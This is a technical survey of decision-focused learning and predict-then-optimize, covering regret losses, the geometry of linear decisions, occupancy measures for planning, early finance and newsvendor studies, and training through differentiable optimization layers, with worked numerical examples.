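# Decision-Focused Learning and Predict-then-Optimize: What They Show About Learning Rewards for Planning Agents

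## Prediction, optimization and the regret of a decision

Decision-focused learning is a method of training a predictive model whose outputs feed an optimizer. A delivery company forecasts travel times, and a route planner turns the forecasts into routes; a fund forecasts returns, and a solver turns them into a portfolio. Operations research calls this setting predict-then-optimize. The common practice is to train the model to forecast as accurately as possible, then run the optimizer. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model according to how well the resulting routes or portfolios perform. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, developed this approach for decisions with linear costs. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, proposed a framework called decision-focused learning for combinatorial problems, which involve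 choosing from a finite but usually enormous set of options.

Sequential planning has the same arrangement. A model estimates a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each action in each situation, and a planning agent chooses the behaviour that maximizes the estimated reward. The theory is simplest for one-shot decisions, such as choosing a route, and includes planning with a learned reward as a special case.

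### From features to a decision

The pipeline starts with a vector of features, x, that the decision maker can observe beforehand, such as the weather, the hour and the day of the week. A predictor, such as a linear regression or a neural network, maps x to ĉ, an estimate of the unknown cost vector c. An optimizer then searches the feasible set S, which contains the decisions that the constraints allow, and returns w*(ĉ), the decision that would have the lowest cost if ĉ were correct. The true cost of that decision is c·w*(ĉ), the sum of the decision's entries, each multiplied by its true cost.

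Much of the theory assumes that the optimizer solves a linear program, which means choosing a list of numbers to minimize or maximize a weighted sum of them, subject to linear equations or inequalities. Shortest paths, matchings and the choice of the best k items all fit this form. When the costs are linear but unknown and the feasible set is known, the setting is called contextual linear optimization. Because a decision's cost is linear in c, its expected cost given x depends on the distribution of c only through the mean, so knowing E[c | x] is enough to make the best possible decision. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, uses this property to explain why the theory concentrates on this setting. The mean is no longer enough once costs enter nonlinearly or the constraints are uncertain. For example, a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing demand does best to order a certain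 quantile of demand, which is generally not its mean.

Two-stage training fits the predictor for accuracy alone, usually by minimizing the squared error ‖ĉ − c‖² over past pairs (x, c), and brings in the optimizer afterwards. Decision-focused learning scores a prediction by its regret, the true cost of the decision taken minus the true cost of the best decision:

```
regret(ĉ, c) = c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c)
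```

Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced this quantity for linear objectives as the SPO loss, after the initials of their title. The second term does not depend on the model, so lowering regret means lowering the true cost of the decisions. Doing this over a training set is a bilevel optimization problem, in which the outer problem sets the model's parameters and its objective depends on the decisions that the inner problem computes from the model's predictions. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), lists the amount of computation as one of the two main obstacles, since straightforward training runs the solver for every example in every pass over the data.

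### Two routes

Suppose a driver can reach a destination by two routes whose true costs are (2, 3). The decision (1, 0) means route 1 and (0, 1) means route 2. A fleet could split its vehicles between the routes, so S is the line segment joining (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best decision is route 1, at cost 2.

| Predicted costs | Squared error | Route taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2.5) | 1.25 | 2 | 1 |
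| (0.5, 6) | 11.25 | 1 | 0 |
| (12, 13) | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| (30, 25) | 1268 | 2 | 1 |

The prediction (3, 2.5) is the most accurate of the four, but it leads the driver to the worse route, at a cost of 3 instead of 2. The prediction (0.5, 6) has nine times the squared error and no regret, because it exaggerates the difference between the routes but still ranks them correctly. Mandi and colleagues make the same point with errors of equal size. In their example, a bag has room for only one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. The predictions (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) both have squared error 1, but only (1.5, 3) leads to the better item.

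The last row is the first multiplied by ten, and the regret is still 1. For given true costs, regret depends only on which option has the lowest predicted cost, so the scale of the prediction does not matter. Doubling the true costs doubles the regret. Regret is also not symmetric, because if (3, 2.5) were the truth and (2, 3) the prediction, the driver would take route 1 and the regret would be only 0.5.

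Zero prediction error implies zero regret, but the table shows that zero regret does not imply zero prediction error. Liu shows that prediction error still bounds regret. Let d = w*(ĉ) − w*(c) be the difference between the decision taken and the best decision. The regret c·d equals (c − ĉ)·d + ĉ·d, and the last term cannot be positive because w*(ĉ) minimizes ĉ·w over the feasible decisions. So regret is at most the size of the prediction error times the size of d. In the first row, d is (−1, 1), the two terms are 1.5 and −0.5, and the regret is 1.

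Both routes are optimal under the prediction ĉ = (0, 0), so the definition of the loss has to specify which one to evaluate. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that if the loss used the best of the tied decisions, a model could reach zero loss by always predicting zero. Their main definition therefore uses the worst of the tied decisions.

Even the best predictor usually has some regret. Suppose route 1 always costs 2 and route 2 costs 1 or 5 with equal probability, so the mean costs are again (2, 3). A driver who knows the means takes route 1. Route 2 is cheaper by 1 on half the days, so the driver's average regret is 0.5. Any prediction that leads the driver to take route 2 has an average regret of 1.5. The difference of 1 equals that prediction's regret measured against the mean costs, and Liu proves that this identity holds in general. It separates the regret caused by randomness in the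 costs from the regret that a better model could remove.

### Normal cones, and why the gradient vanishes

Each possible prediction is a point in a plane, with the predicted cost of route 1 on the horizontal axis and that of route 2 on the vertical axis. Above the diagonal, where route 1 has the lower predicted cost, the optimizer returns route 1; below it, the optimizer returns route 2. The true cost vector (2, 3) lies a little above the diagonal, the prediction (0.5, 6) far above it, and the prediction (3, 2.5) a little below. Each half of the plane is a normal cone, the set of all cost vectors for which a given decision is optimal. Regret is 0 throughout the upper half and 1 throughout the lower half, with a jump at the diagonal.

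With more options, there are more wedges. Let S be a polygon and draw an arrow in the direction in which cost falls fastest. The optimal decision is the corner that lies farthest along the arrow. As the arrow turns, the same corner stays optimal until the arrow is perpendicular to one of the polygon's sides, and then the optimum jumps to the corner at the other end of that side. Each corner is therefore optimal for a wedge of cost vectors, and the wedges together fill the space. Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, prove that in any dimension a corner is optimal if and only if no neighbouring corner has a lower cost.

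A prediction's distance to degeneracy is how far it can move before the decision changes, and it matters for choosing which data to collect. For the true costs (2, 3), the nearest tie is at (2.5, 2.5), so any prediction with squared error below 0.5 gives the right route.

The flat regions are a serious obstacle to training because neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss and then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. For regret, the chain rule splits this computation into the effect of the parameters on the prediction, of the prediction on the decision, and of the decision on the loss. The second factor is zero inside every cone, because a small change in ĉ leaves the decision unchanged, and it is undefined on the borders. In the two-route instance, moving the bad prediction from (3, 2.5) to (2.9, 2.5) is a step in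 the right direction, but the driver still takes route 2 and the regret is still 1. The gradient is therefore zero at almost every prediction, including bad ones, and most of the technical work in the field is on ways around this.

In theory, averaging over many cases makes regret vary smoothly with prediction error. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) considers a population of cases whose mean costs spread smoothly over the cost space, and gives each prediction an error of size ε. The error can change the decision only in cases within about ε of a border, and there the wrong decision's true cost is only about ε higher than the right one's. Expected regret, beyond what is unavoidable given x, therefore grows like ε². The paper's simulations on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube gave exponents between 1.980 and 2.016. Only the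 part of the error that points across a border can change the decision. Adding 10 to both routes, as in the third row of the table, moves the prediction parallel to the diagonal, so the decision stays the same. But a training set is finite, and the average of finitely many step functions is still a step function, so this result does not by itself give a usable gradient.

### Misspecification

Wilder and colleagues observe that every model makes some errors in complex tasks, and that the training loss determines where those errors fall. If models could be perfect, two-stage training would be enough. Squared error does not depend on whether an error changes a decision. The choice of loss matters most under misspecification, when no model in the chosen class matches the process that generated the data, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a curve.

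Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with a network of two edges, 20 observations and one feature x between 0 and 2. Each edge's cost varies nonlinearly with x but is modeled as a straight line, so the predicted best edge changes where the lines cross. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the more expensive edge over a range of x. The lines that minimize regret fit the data poorly but make no wrong choice on it. Any pair of lines does equally well if they cross between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9 and the correct edge is cheaper on each side. Minimizing regret therefore determines roughly where the lines cross but almost nothing else about the costs. In a similar example from Liu, the least-squares fit has by far the higher R² (the share of variance explained) but switches routes at about x = 4, while the correct threshold is near 1.

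### Rewards, policies and occupancy measures

A driver chooses once, but an agent that acts repeatedly, and whose actions change its later options, needs a richer model. The standard one is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ, here below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its value J(π) is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

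The value is not linear in the policy, because changing what the agent does in one state changes how often it reaches the others. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure η(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy visits state s and takes action a there. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, build their analysis on the identity that follows from exchanging two sums:

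```
J(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_(s,a) Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) · R(s, a)
     = Σ_(s,a) R(s, a) · [ Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) ]
     = η·R
```

The value of a fixed policy is thus linear in the reward, and the occupancy measure gives the weights. If the driver chooses between the two routes every morning and γ = 0.9, there is a single state, and the discounted number of mornings is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Taking route 1 every day has occupancy (10, 0) and, with true rewards (−2, −3), value −20. Taking route 2 every day has occupancy (0, 10) and value −30, and tossing a coin each morning has occupancy (5, 5) and value −25. A planner that uses the predicted rewards (−3, −2.5) takes route 2 every day and has a regret of 10, which is the single-decision regret of 1 multiplied by the ten discounted mornings.

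With several states, not every list of weights is achievable. For each state, the discounted visits must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

```
Σ_a η(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_(s',a') P(s | s', a') · η(s', a')     for every s, with η ≥ 0
```

Here μ is the starting distribution and P gives the transition probabilities. The constraints are linear in η, so finding the best policy is a linear program. Dividing the solution's η(s, a) by the total for state s, wherever that total is positive, gives a policy. Karwowski and colleagues also show that the feasible set, a higher-dimensional relative of the driver's line segment, is the convex hull of the points that belong to deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. The earlier geometry therefore still applies, with rewards in place of costs and a maximum in place of a minimum. Reward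 space divides into cones, one for each corner of the feasible set, and two reward functions inside the same cone lead to the same optimal behaviour, however much their values differ.

That transfer requires known transition probabilities. If a model predicts the transitions as well, the feasible set depends on the prediction. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) notes that an occupancy measure computed from predicted transitions generally violates the true constraints, and can then appear to earn more true reward than any real policy could. The true regret of the resulting policy is still piecewise constant in the predicted parameters, so the zero-gradient problem remains.

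### What proofs, benchmarks and field studies can establish

A proof covers every problem that meets its assumptions, but it is hard to judge whether a given problem does. The best-known result in the field concerns the SPO+ loss, a convex surrogate that Elmachtoub and Grigas minimize in place of regret. The result assumes, among other things, that the distribution of costs is symmetric about its mean. Travel times plausibly violate this assumption because of occasional severe delays. Liu observes that people use these methods on a much larger class of problems than the statistical guarantees cover.

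In a benchmark experiment, the researcher knows the true cost of every option, including those the optimizer rejected, and can compute regret exactly. The researcher can also keep the data, model and solver fixed and change only the training loss, so that any difference in regret comes from the loss. Mandi and colleagues compared eleven methods on seven problems in this way. Such tests cannot show how often practical problems resemble the chosen ones. In their simulations, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that the value of their approach generally grew as the model became more misspecified. Because the experimenter chooses the degree of misspecification in a simulation, the size of an advantage on synthetic data depends partly on the experiment's design.

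A field study measures the outcome an organization cares about under working conditions, where staff overrule the optimizer and some constraints are missing from the program. It can rarely measure regret, because a driver who takes route 2 learns that it cost 3 but never finds out that route 1 would have cost 2. Field studies therefore compare average outcomes between groups that work under different systems. A randomized comparison can show that a system helped in that place and period, but it is weaker evidence of why, since a newly deployed system often differs from the one it replaces in more than its training loss.

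## Early studies in statistics, inventory control and finance

The idea of fitting a model to the decisions it leads to is about twenty years older than the name decision-focused learning. *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (Bengio, 1998), a working paper on research that first appeared in 1997, applied it to a portfolio of shares. Bengio first took the usual approach of training a neural network to predict each share's return over the next three months and passing the predictions to a trading rule. As training went on, the squared error gradually fell, but the profits went up and down.

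### Training a trading network on profit

The data covered 35 major companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange, monthly from December 1984 to February 1995. A single network with about three hidden units was used for all the shares. Its five inputs were two macroeconomic variables and three variables describing the company's profitability and past price changes.

Bengio uses the chain rule to argue for changing the loss. Suppose an analyst trains the forecasting network on squared error, then tunes the trading rule for profit. The slope of profit with respect to the forecasts is generally still not zero, so some small change in the forecasts would raise profit. Training the network and the rule together uses that slope. The argument applies to profit on the training data and doesn't guarantee higher profit on new data.

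Using the slope requires a trading rule that responds smoothly to the forecasts. Bengio's first rule sorted shares into good, neutral and bad with hand-set thresholds, then sold part of the bad holdings to buy good ones. The second rule replaced the thresholds with smooth scores between 0 and 1 and had nine parameters, trained along with the network. The training criterion was the portfolio's total logarithmic growth after a 1 percent charge on every purchase or sale of shares. Because the charge depends on what the portfolio already holds, each month's decision affects the next, so training had to carry gradients back through the whole sequence of months.

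In the six test years, from March 1989 to February 1995, buying and holding all the shares returned 6.8 percent a year. The network trained on squared error returned 9.7 percent on average, and the network trained on profit returned 14.2 percent. The comparison changed the trading rule as well as the loss, so the difference of 4.5 points can't be attributed to the loss alone. The standard deviations (1.2 and 1.6 points) come from ten runs that had different starting weights but traded the same shares in the same six years. On the training data the advantage was 11 points, which suggests that much of what the profit-trained network learned did not carry over to the test years. Bengio also ran the comparison on artificial returns, generated by a network with ten hidden units plus noise, which the smaller predictor could not match exactly. Training on profit raised the excess return over buy-and-hold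 from 4.6 to 6.9 percent.

A larger test was less favourable. Chapados and Bengio (2002), in *Cost Functions and Model Combination for VaR-based Asset Allocation using Neural Networks*, divided money among 14 sectors of the Toronto market, using monthly data from 1971 to 1996. One kind of network forecast returns, which a standard formula turned into a portfolio. The other kind chose the portfolio directly and learned from profit after trading costs, and one version of it also received its own previous recommendation. They scaled every portfolio to the same value at risk, the loss it should exceed in only about 5 percent of months. Averaged over all training settings, the forecasting networks earned about 2.5 cents a month more per dollar at risk than either version of the decision network, a statistically significant difference. In settings with a weak penalty on the network's inputs, the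 decision network that received its previous recommendation came out ahead by 2.2 cents (p = 0.046). They drew no definitive conclusion about which approach was better, but found that the decision networks were much more sensitive to the training settings. Dorion and Bengio (2003), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on a Portfolio Management Training Criterion*, report that a comparison by Chapados in 2000 also favoured the forecasting model, though the two performed equally well in some settings.

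Chapados and Bengio also encountered the scale invariance shown in the two-route table. Portfolios were rescaled to a fixed value at risk, so doubling all of a network's recommendations produced the same final portfolio and the same loss. This could make training diverge, so they devised a penalty that pulled the recommendations towards a chosen overall size. In the experiments on the Toronto sectors, they preferred to penalize the distance from a reference portfolio that held each sector at its weight in the market index.

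### Operational statistics and the newsvendor

In the newsvendor problem, a seller buys stock at unit cost c before knowing demand, sells at price p and loses the cost of anything left over. Suppose demand is exponential with mean θ, so that it exceeds q with probability e^(−q/θ). The expected profit from ordering q units is

```
p·θ·(1 − e^(−q/θ)) − c·q
```

An extra unit costs c and earns p only if it sells. The best order quantity q is therefore the one that demand exceeds with probability c/p. With r = p/c, this gives q = θ·ln(r).

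The seller does not know θ but has n past demands with sample mean m. In two-stage estimation, the seller substitutes m for θ and orders m·ln(r). Liyanage and Shanthikumar (2005), in *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics*, showed that separating estimation from profit maximization leads to a suboptimal policy, even though m is unbiased and is the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ. They proposed instead an operational statistic, a function of the data that gives the order directly.

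For exponential demand the calculation is short. Consider orders of the form z·m, where z is a number to choose. The sum of n exponential demands follows a gamma distribution, and averaging e^(−z·m/θ) over all possible samples gives (1 + z/n)^(−n). Expected profit is then

```
c·θ·[ r·(1 − (1 + z/n)^(−n)) − z ]
```

The unknown mean θ only multiplies the whole expression, so the same z is best whatever θ is. Setting the derivative to zero gives r·(1 + z/n)^(−(n+1)) = 1, and hence

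```
z = n·(r^(1/(n+1)) − 1)
```

When there are two past demands and the price is four times the cost, the plug-in multiplier ln(4) is 1.386 and the best multiplier is 1.175. The table compares these orders with three others.

| How the seller sets the order (n = 2, r = 4) | Order | Expected profit, in units of c·θ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit on the two past days | the larger past demand | 1.167 |
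| Plug in the multiple of m with the lowest squared error | 0.924·m | 1.205 |
| Plug in m | 1.386·m | 1.218 |
| Best multiple of m | 1.175·m | 1.238 |
| Know the true mean | 1.386·θ | 1.614 |

The best multiple earns about 1.6 percent more than the plug-in order for every value of θ, though the gain falls to about 0.06 percent with ten past demands. Because the exponential model is correct here, the gain comes from allowing for the error in m, not from correcting misspecification. Raising the multiplier adds the most units when the sample happened to run high and the order is already too large, so a somewhat lower multiplier earns more.

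The second row is a case where a more accurate estimate leads to a worse decision. Shrinking the sample mean m by a third cuts its expected squared error from θ²/2 to θ²/3, but the resulting order earns less than one based on m. In the first row, the seller fits the order to profit on past data, which is the most literal form of decision-focused learning. This seller earns the least because two days of data are too few to learn from without a model. The operational statistic does better because it maximizes profit averaged over all the samples that an exponential distribution could produce.

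The formula gives the best multiple of m, but an order could depend on the data in some other way. *Solving operational statistics via a Bayesian analysis* (Chu, Shanthikumar and Shen, 2008) showed how to find the optimal operational statistic, which had been an open question. The exponential case shows how a Bayesian calculation can arrive at such an order. The calculation gives each possible θ a prior weight proportional to 1/θ², updates it with the n past demands, and averages over θ. The probability that the next demand exceeds q is then (1 + q/(n·m))^(−(n+1)), and setting this equal to 1/r gives exactly the order derived above. So estimating first and optimizing second does no harm in this example, provided the first step passes on a whole distribution instead of a single number. The result depends heavily on the prior, though, and the more common weight 1/θ leads to an order of 2·m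 and an expected profit of only 1.000. The extra factor of 1/θ stops large values of θ, where profits are larger in money terms, from dominating the average, so the estimation does take the objective into account through the prior.

### Directed regression

Operational statistics improved on plug-in estimation when the model was right and data were scarce. *Directed Regression* (Kao, Van Roy and Yan, 2009) studied linear regression with missing features, where the model is wrong. Its motivating example is an advertising campaign aimed at several classes of customer. Reaching u customers of a class costs γ·u², and each brings in an uncertain revenue y. An advertiser who predicts ŷ should reach ŷ/(2γ) customers, and completing the square gives a regret of (ŷ − y)²/(4γ). Regret is therefore squared error weighted by 1/(4γ), so errors matter most in the classes that are cheapest to reach. Ordinary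 least squares weights all classes equally. Because the same few coefficients serve every class, improving the fit for one class usually worsens it for another, and the weights determine which classes are fit better.

Kao and colleagues call the coefficients that minimize the decision loss on the training data "empirical optimization". Directed regression blends them with the least-squares coefficients:

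```
r_DR = (1 − λ)·r_OLS + λ·r_EO
```

Cross-validation, which tests each candidate λ on data held out from the fit, chooses the blend. The paper also proves what the ideal blend would be in a simplified model, where the missing features are uncorrelated with the observed ones and equally likely to point in any direction:

```
λ = 1 / (1 + σ_w² / (N·σ_ε²))
```

Here N is the number of training examples, σ_w the size of the noise and σ_ε the strength of the missing features. If no features are missing, σ_ε is zero and least squares is optimal. As σ_ε or N grows, λ approaches 1 and nearly all the weight goes to the decision-focused coefficients. With σ_w = 5 and σ_ε = 1, for example, the two sets of coefficients get equal weight at 25 examples. Kao and colleagues explain that least squares is biased towards the wrong decisions when features are missing, but its coefficients vary less from one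 sample to another.

Their experiments used synthetic data with 15 quantities to predict and 60 relevant features, of which the regression usually used 50. Over 100 trials with 20 training examples, least squares and empirical optimization each had an excess loss about 20 percent larger than the blend's. Least squares matched the blend when there were fewer examples or when the regression used all 60 features, and empirical optimization matched it when there were more examples. Because the data were synthetic and features were left out by design, these results are weak evidence of how large the gain would be in a real campaign. The pattern agrees with the first row of the newsvendor table, where fitting the decision directly to very little data did more harm than good. More general comparisons of integrated and two-stage estimation came later.

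### Features, quantiles and prescriptive analytics

Records in operations research seldom consist only of past demands. Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, report that in their practical experience most of the data are auxiliary quantities that are merely associated with the demand or return of interest. They formulate the task as conditional stochastic optimization, which means choosing the decision z with the lowest expected cost given the observed features:

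```
minimize over z:   E[ cost(z, Y) | X = x ]
```

Here Y is the uncertain quantity, such as demand. They also propose a coefficient of prescriptiveness, P, an analogue of R² that measures how much the data help with the decision.

A newsvendor can solve a problem of this kind without forecasting demand. Suppose tomorrow looks rainy, the unit cost is 1, the price is 4, and demand on the last five rainy days was 8, 10, 14, 18 and 30. Ordering the average, 16, would have earned 35.2 a day. Ordering 18 would have earned 36.4, the most possible with a fixed order. The seller needs an order that covers demand on about three days in four, and average demand isn't tied to that fraction.

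Liu derives that the seller should order the (p − c)/p quantile of demand, conditional on x when there are features. Liu cites Ban and Rudin's newsvendor work as an example of how much such a point prediction can simplify learning. The seller can choose a formula for the order, such as a weighted sum of the features, and pick the weights that minimize the average of c·q + p·max(D − q, 0) over past demands D. This is quantile regression. In the example, each unit ordered in excess adds 1 to this loss and each unit short adds 3. For a weighted sum of features the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global, and the loss changes whenever the order does. Because the forecast and the decision are the same number, the flat regions that make regret so hard to minimize for the two routes do not arise. Even within inventory control, however, Liu reports counterexamples with several items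 in which no point forecast of demand leads to the optimal decision.

Most of these studies handled one decision with a closed-form answer. The newsvendor's order is a quantile and the advertiser's decision is a constant multiple of a forecast, so an analyst can derive by hand how each decision responds to the forecast. Bengio did handle a sequence of trades, but with a trading rule designed to be smooth instead of an optimizer. A route planner's answer comes from a solver and changes in jumps, so training a predictor for it requires a way to pass gradients through the solver. Neural networks with embedded optimizers later provided this for some problems. Kao and colleagues also assumed that each decision has an immediate cost and no further consequences. They described this as a single-period version of the kind of reinforcement learning where an algorithm predicts the sum of future rewards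 from each state and uses the prediction to choose its actions. They left the case of several periods to future work.

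## Training through a differentiable optimization problem

Most solvers have no formula for their answer, but every optimal answer satisfies a known set of equations. If the answer changes smoothly with the predictions, differentiating those equations gives its rate of change. *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) used this method, called implicit differentiation, to build an optimizer into a neural network as a layer.

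### Differentiating the optimality conditions

The optimizer in OptNet solves a quadratic program, which minimizes a quadratic function subject to linear constraints:

```
minimize over w:   ½·wᵀQw + ĉ·w     subject to   Aw = b,  Fw ≤ h
```

Suppose the quadratic part curves upwards in every direction, so that there is exactly one best decision w. A feasible w is optimal if and only if there are multipliers, ν for the equalities and λ ≥ 0 for the inequalities, that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

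```
Qw + ĉ + Aᵀν + Fᵀλ = 0
Aw − b = 0
λ_i·(Fw − h)_i = 0     for every inequality i
```

The top line means that the constraints block every small move that would lower the cost. The multipliers measure how strongly each constraint opposes such moves, and the bottom line means that an inequality's multiplier can be nonzero only if w satisfies that inequality with equality.

Now change the prediction by a small amount dĉ. The decision and the multipliers shift by dw, dν and dλ, and the conditions must still hold, so

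```
Q·dw + Aᵀdν + Fᵀdλ = −dĉ
A·dw = 0
λ_i·(F·dw)_i + (Fw − h)_i·dλ_i = 0     for every inequality i
```

The solver has already found w, ν and λ, so only the shifts are unknown, and they enter linearly. Solving the system for a unit change in one predicted cost shows how the whole decision responds to that cost. Training only needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted costs. A single solve with the transposed matrix, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the decision on the right-hand side, gives this for all the costs at once.

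The equations also show when the gradient will be zero. If an inequality is slack, its multiplier stays at zero and the constraint has no effect on dw. If the inequality is tight and its multiplier is positive, then (F·dw)_i = 0, so the decision can only move along that constraint. A decision held at a corner by such constraints cannot move in any direction, so dw and the gradient are zero.

Factorizing the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its size, but reusing the factors for another right-hand side takes only quadratic time. Amos and Kolter's solver already factorizes essentially the same matrix to find the solution, so computing the gradient adds almost no time. Finding the solution still takes substantial computation. Their solver took 0.18 seconds on a graphics processor for a batch of 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 inequalities each, against 4.7 seconds for the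 commercial solver Gurobi on a four-core processor. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000 variables.

Amos and Kolter also found these layers hard to train from scratch. On a signal-denoising task, a layer that started from random constraints had a test error of 53.3, while a standard hand-designed program had 16.5. When they started from the hand-designed program and tuned it, the error fell to 14.4.

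### From quadratic programs to convex programs

OptNet requires the user to arrange the problem into the matrices above by hand. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, released software, cvxpylayers, that accepts a convex problem in ordinary notation and translates it into a cone program:

```
minimize over x:   p·x     subject to   b − Ax ∈ K
```

K is a convex cone, a set that contains all sums and nonnegative multiples of its members. Choosing the cone of vectors with no negative entries gives a linear program, and other cones express limits on a vector's length. Any convex program can take this form.

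The software translates the predictions into the data (A, b, p), solves the cone program, and reads off the user's variables. It combines the derivatives of these steps using the chain rule. Restrictions on how predictions may enter the problem keep the translation linear apart from a constant, so the software can store it as a sparse matrix and differentiate it by transposing. This cut the translation time for a logistic regression problem from 18.9 to 1.5 milliseconds. The derivative of the solving step comes from the cone program's optimality conditions, as in OptNet. Where the derivative does not exist, the linear system used to compute it may have no unique solution, and the software substitutes a least-squares solution, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as a heuristic.

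Because the method uses only the conditions that hold at the solution, it works with any solver for cone programs. The main alternative, recording and differentiating through every iteration of a solver, gives an approximate derivative and has to be adapted to each algorithm. On a sparse quadratic program with 1,024 variables, cvxpylayers was about five times as fast as the OptNet solver, and their speeds were comparable on a smaller dense one. In a control example, Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy that chose each action by solving a small convex program. The starting policy was designed without regard to the limits on the controls, and training reduced the average cost over 25 steps by roughly 40 percent.

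### Task-based learning for inventory, power and batteries

*Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017) applied implicit differentiation to decisions under uncertainty. The model predicts a probability distribution for an unknown quantity such as demand, and a solver chooses the action with the lowest expected cost under that distribution. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cost that this action incurs on the observed data.

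Their inventory problem is a newsvendor problem with linear and quadratic penalties for ordering too much or too little, and shortages cost more than surpluses. They generated synthetic data from a known model and compared task-based training with maximum likelihood, which fits the distribution to the data, and with a network that outputs the order directly, without a solver. When the true model was linear, a linear model trained by maximum likelihood did best, as theory predicts for a correctly specified model. When the true model was nonlinear and the fitted model was linear, task-based training did much better than maximum likelihood, and the direct network also did badly. Task-based training also beat maximum likelihood when both used a neural network, even when the true model was linear, because the network trained by maximum likelihood needed more data to converge.

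The electricity experiment used data from a real grid, with seven years for training and the following 1.75 years for testing. An operator schedules generation for each of the next 24 hours and cannot change output by more than a set amount from one hour to the next. Each unit of shortage carries a penalty of 50 and each unit of excess a penalty of 0.5, with a further quadratic penalty for any mismatch. The baseline was a neural network with two hidden layers, trained to predict demand by minimizing squared error. The solver received its predictions along with a fixed estimate of their variance, so the baseline's schedules also took into account the larger penalty for shortages. Donti and colleagues then continued training this network to reduce the total penalty of the schedules.

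The baseline had the lowest prediction error, but the task-trained network's schedules cost 38.6 percent less over ten runs. They also cost 8.6 percent less than the schedules of a network trained on squared error with extra weight on the examples that had led to costly schedules. The two figures imply that reweighting alone, without any gradient through the solver, reduced the cost by about 33 percent, which is most of the gain. However, the reweighted network's results varied greatly between runs, and reweighting works only when each decision has its own separate cost. The direct network could not learn to stay within the limit on hourly changes, which the solver enforces.

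Part of the remaining gain may come from the fixed variance. Donti and colleagues assumed that demand was normally distributed with constant variance because this made the optimization tractable, though they knew neither assumption held. Training on cost can shift the predicted demand to compensate.

In the third experiment, a battery operator decides when to buy and sell electricity over 24 hours, given uncertain prices. The objective combines trading costs with a penalty of weight λ for deviating from half charge and a smaller penalty for fast charging and discharging. The baseline again minimized squared error, here in predicting prices. The training data covered about five years and the test data one year.

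| Weight λ | Cost, trained on squared error | Cost, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.45 ± 4.67 | −2.92 ± 0.30 |
| 1 | 4.96 ± 4.85 | 2.28 ± 2.99 |
| 10 | 131 ± 145 | 95.9 ± 29.8 |
| 35 | 173 ± 7.38 | 170 ± 2.16 |

Lower costs are better, and a negative cost is a net gain. Task-based training had the better average in every row, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Donti and colleagues report a 102 percent improvement for the first row, which is large mainly because the baseline's cost is close to zero. Task-based training more clearly reduced how much costs varied from run to run. Donti and colleagues attribute this to schedules that hedge against price spikes, which both networks predicted poorly.

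### Adding a quadratic term to a linear program

All three of these problems have a quadratic term in their objective. The two-route problem is linear, so Q = 0, and its solution is always at a corner unless the routes tie. When the predicted costs differ, the linear system has a unique solution, dw = 0. Wilder and colleagues attribute the missing gradient to the matrix in that system becoming singular when Q is zero, but for the two routes this happens only when the predicted costs are equal.

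Their remedy is to add a small quadratic penalty during training and remove it when making real decisions. For costs, the solver minimizes

```
ĉ·w + (g/2)·‖w‖²
```

where g sets the strength of the smoothing (Wilder and colleagues write γ for g/2). For the two routes, w₁ + w₂ = 1, and if both shares are positive, the top KKT condition gives g·w₁ + ĉ₁ + ν = 0 and g·w₂ + ĉ₂ + ν = 0. Subtracting one from the other and using the fact that the shares sum to 1 gives

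```
share on route 1 = 1/2 + (ĉ₂ − ĉ₁)/(2g),   clipped to [0, 1]
```

The penalty is lowest for an even split, so the smoothed solver divides the traffic whenever the predicted costs are close. With true costs (2, 3), the regret of a split is 1 minus the share on route 1. The table shows the results for the bad prediction (3, 2.5) at four penalty strengths.

| g | Share on route 1 under (3, 2.5) | Regret of that split | Gradient of regret in (ĉ₁, ĉ₂) | Share on route 1 under the true costs |
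|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.917 | (0.833, −0.833) | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.525 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.55 |

At g = 1, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.6 changes the prediction to (2.7, 2.8), and the unsmoothed solver then takes the right route. At g = 0.1, the formula gives route 1 a share of −2, which is clipped to 0, so the gradient vanishes. The predicted cost of route 1 would have to fall by 0.4, the multiplier on the constraint that its share cannot be negative, before the smoothed solver sent any traffic that way. Until then, small changes in the prediction don't change the solution, just as without smoothing.

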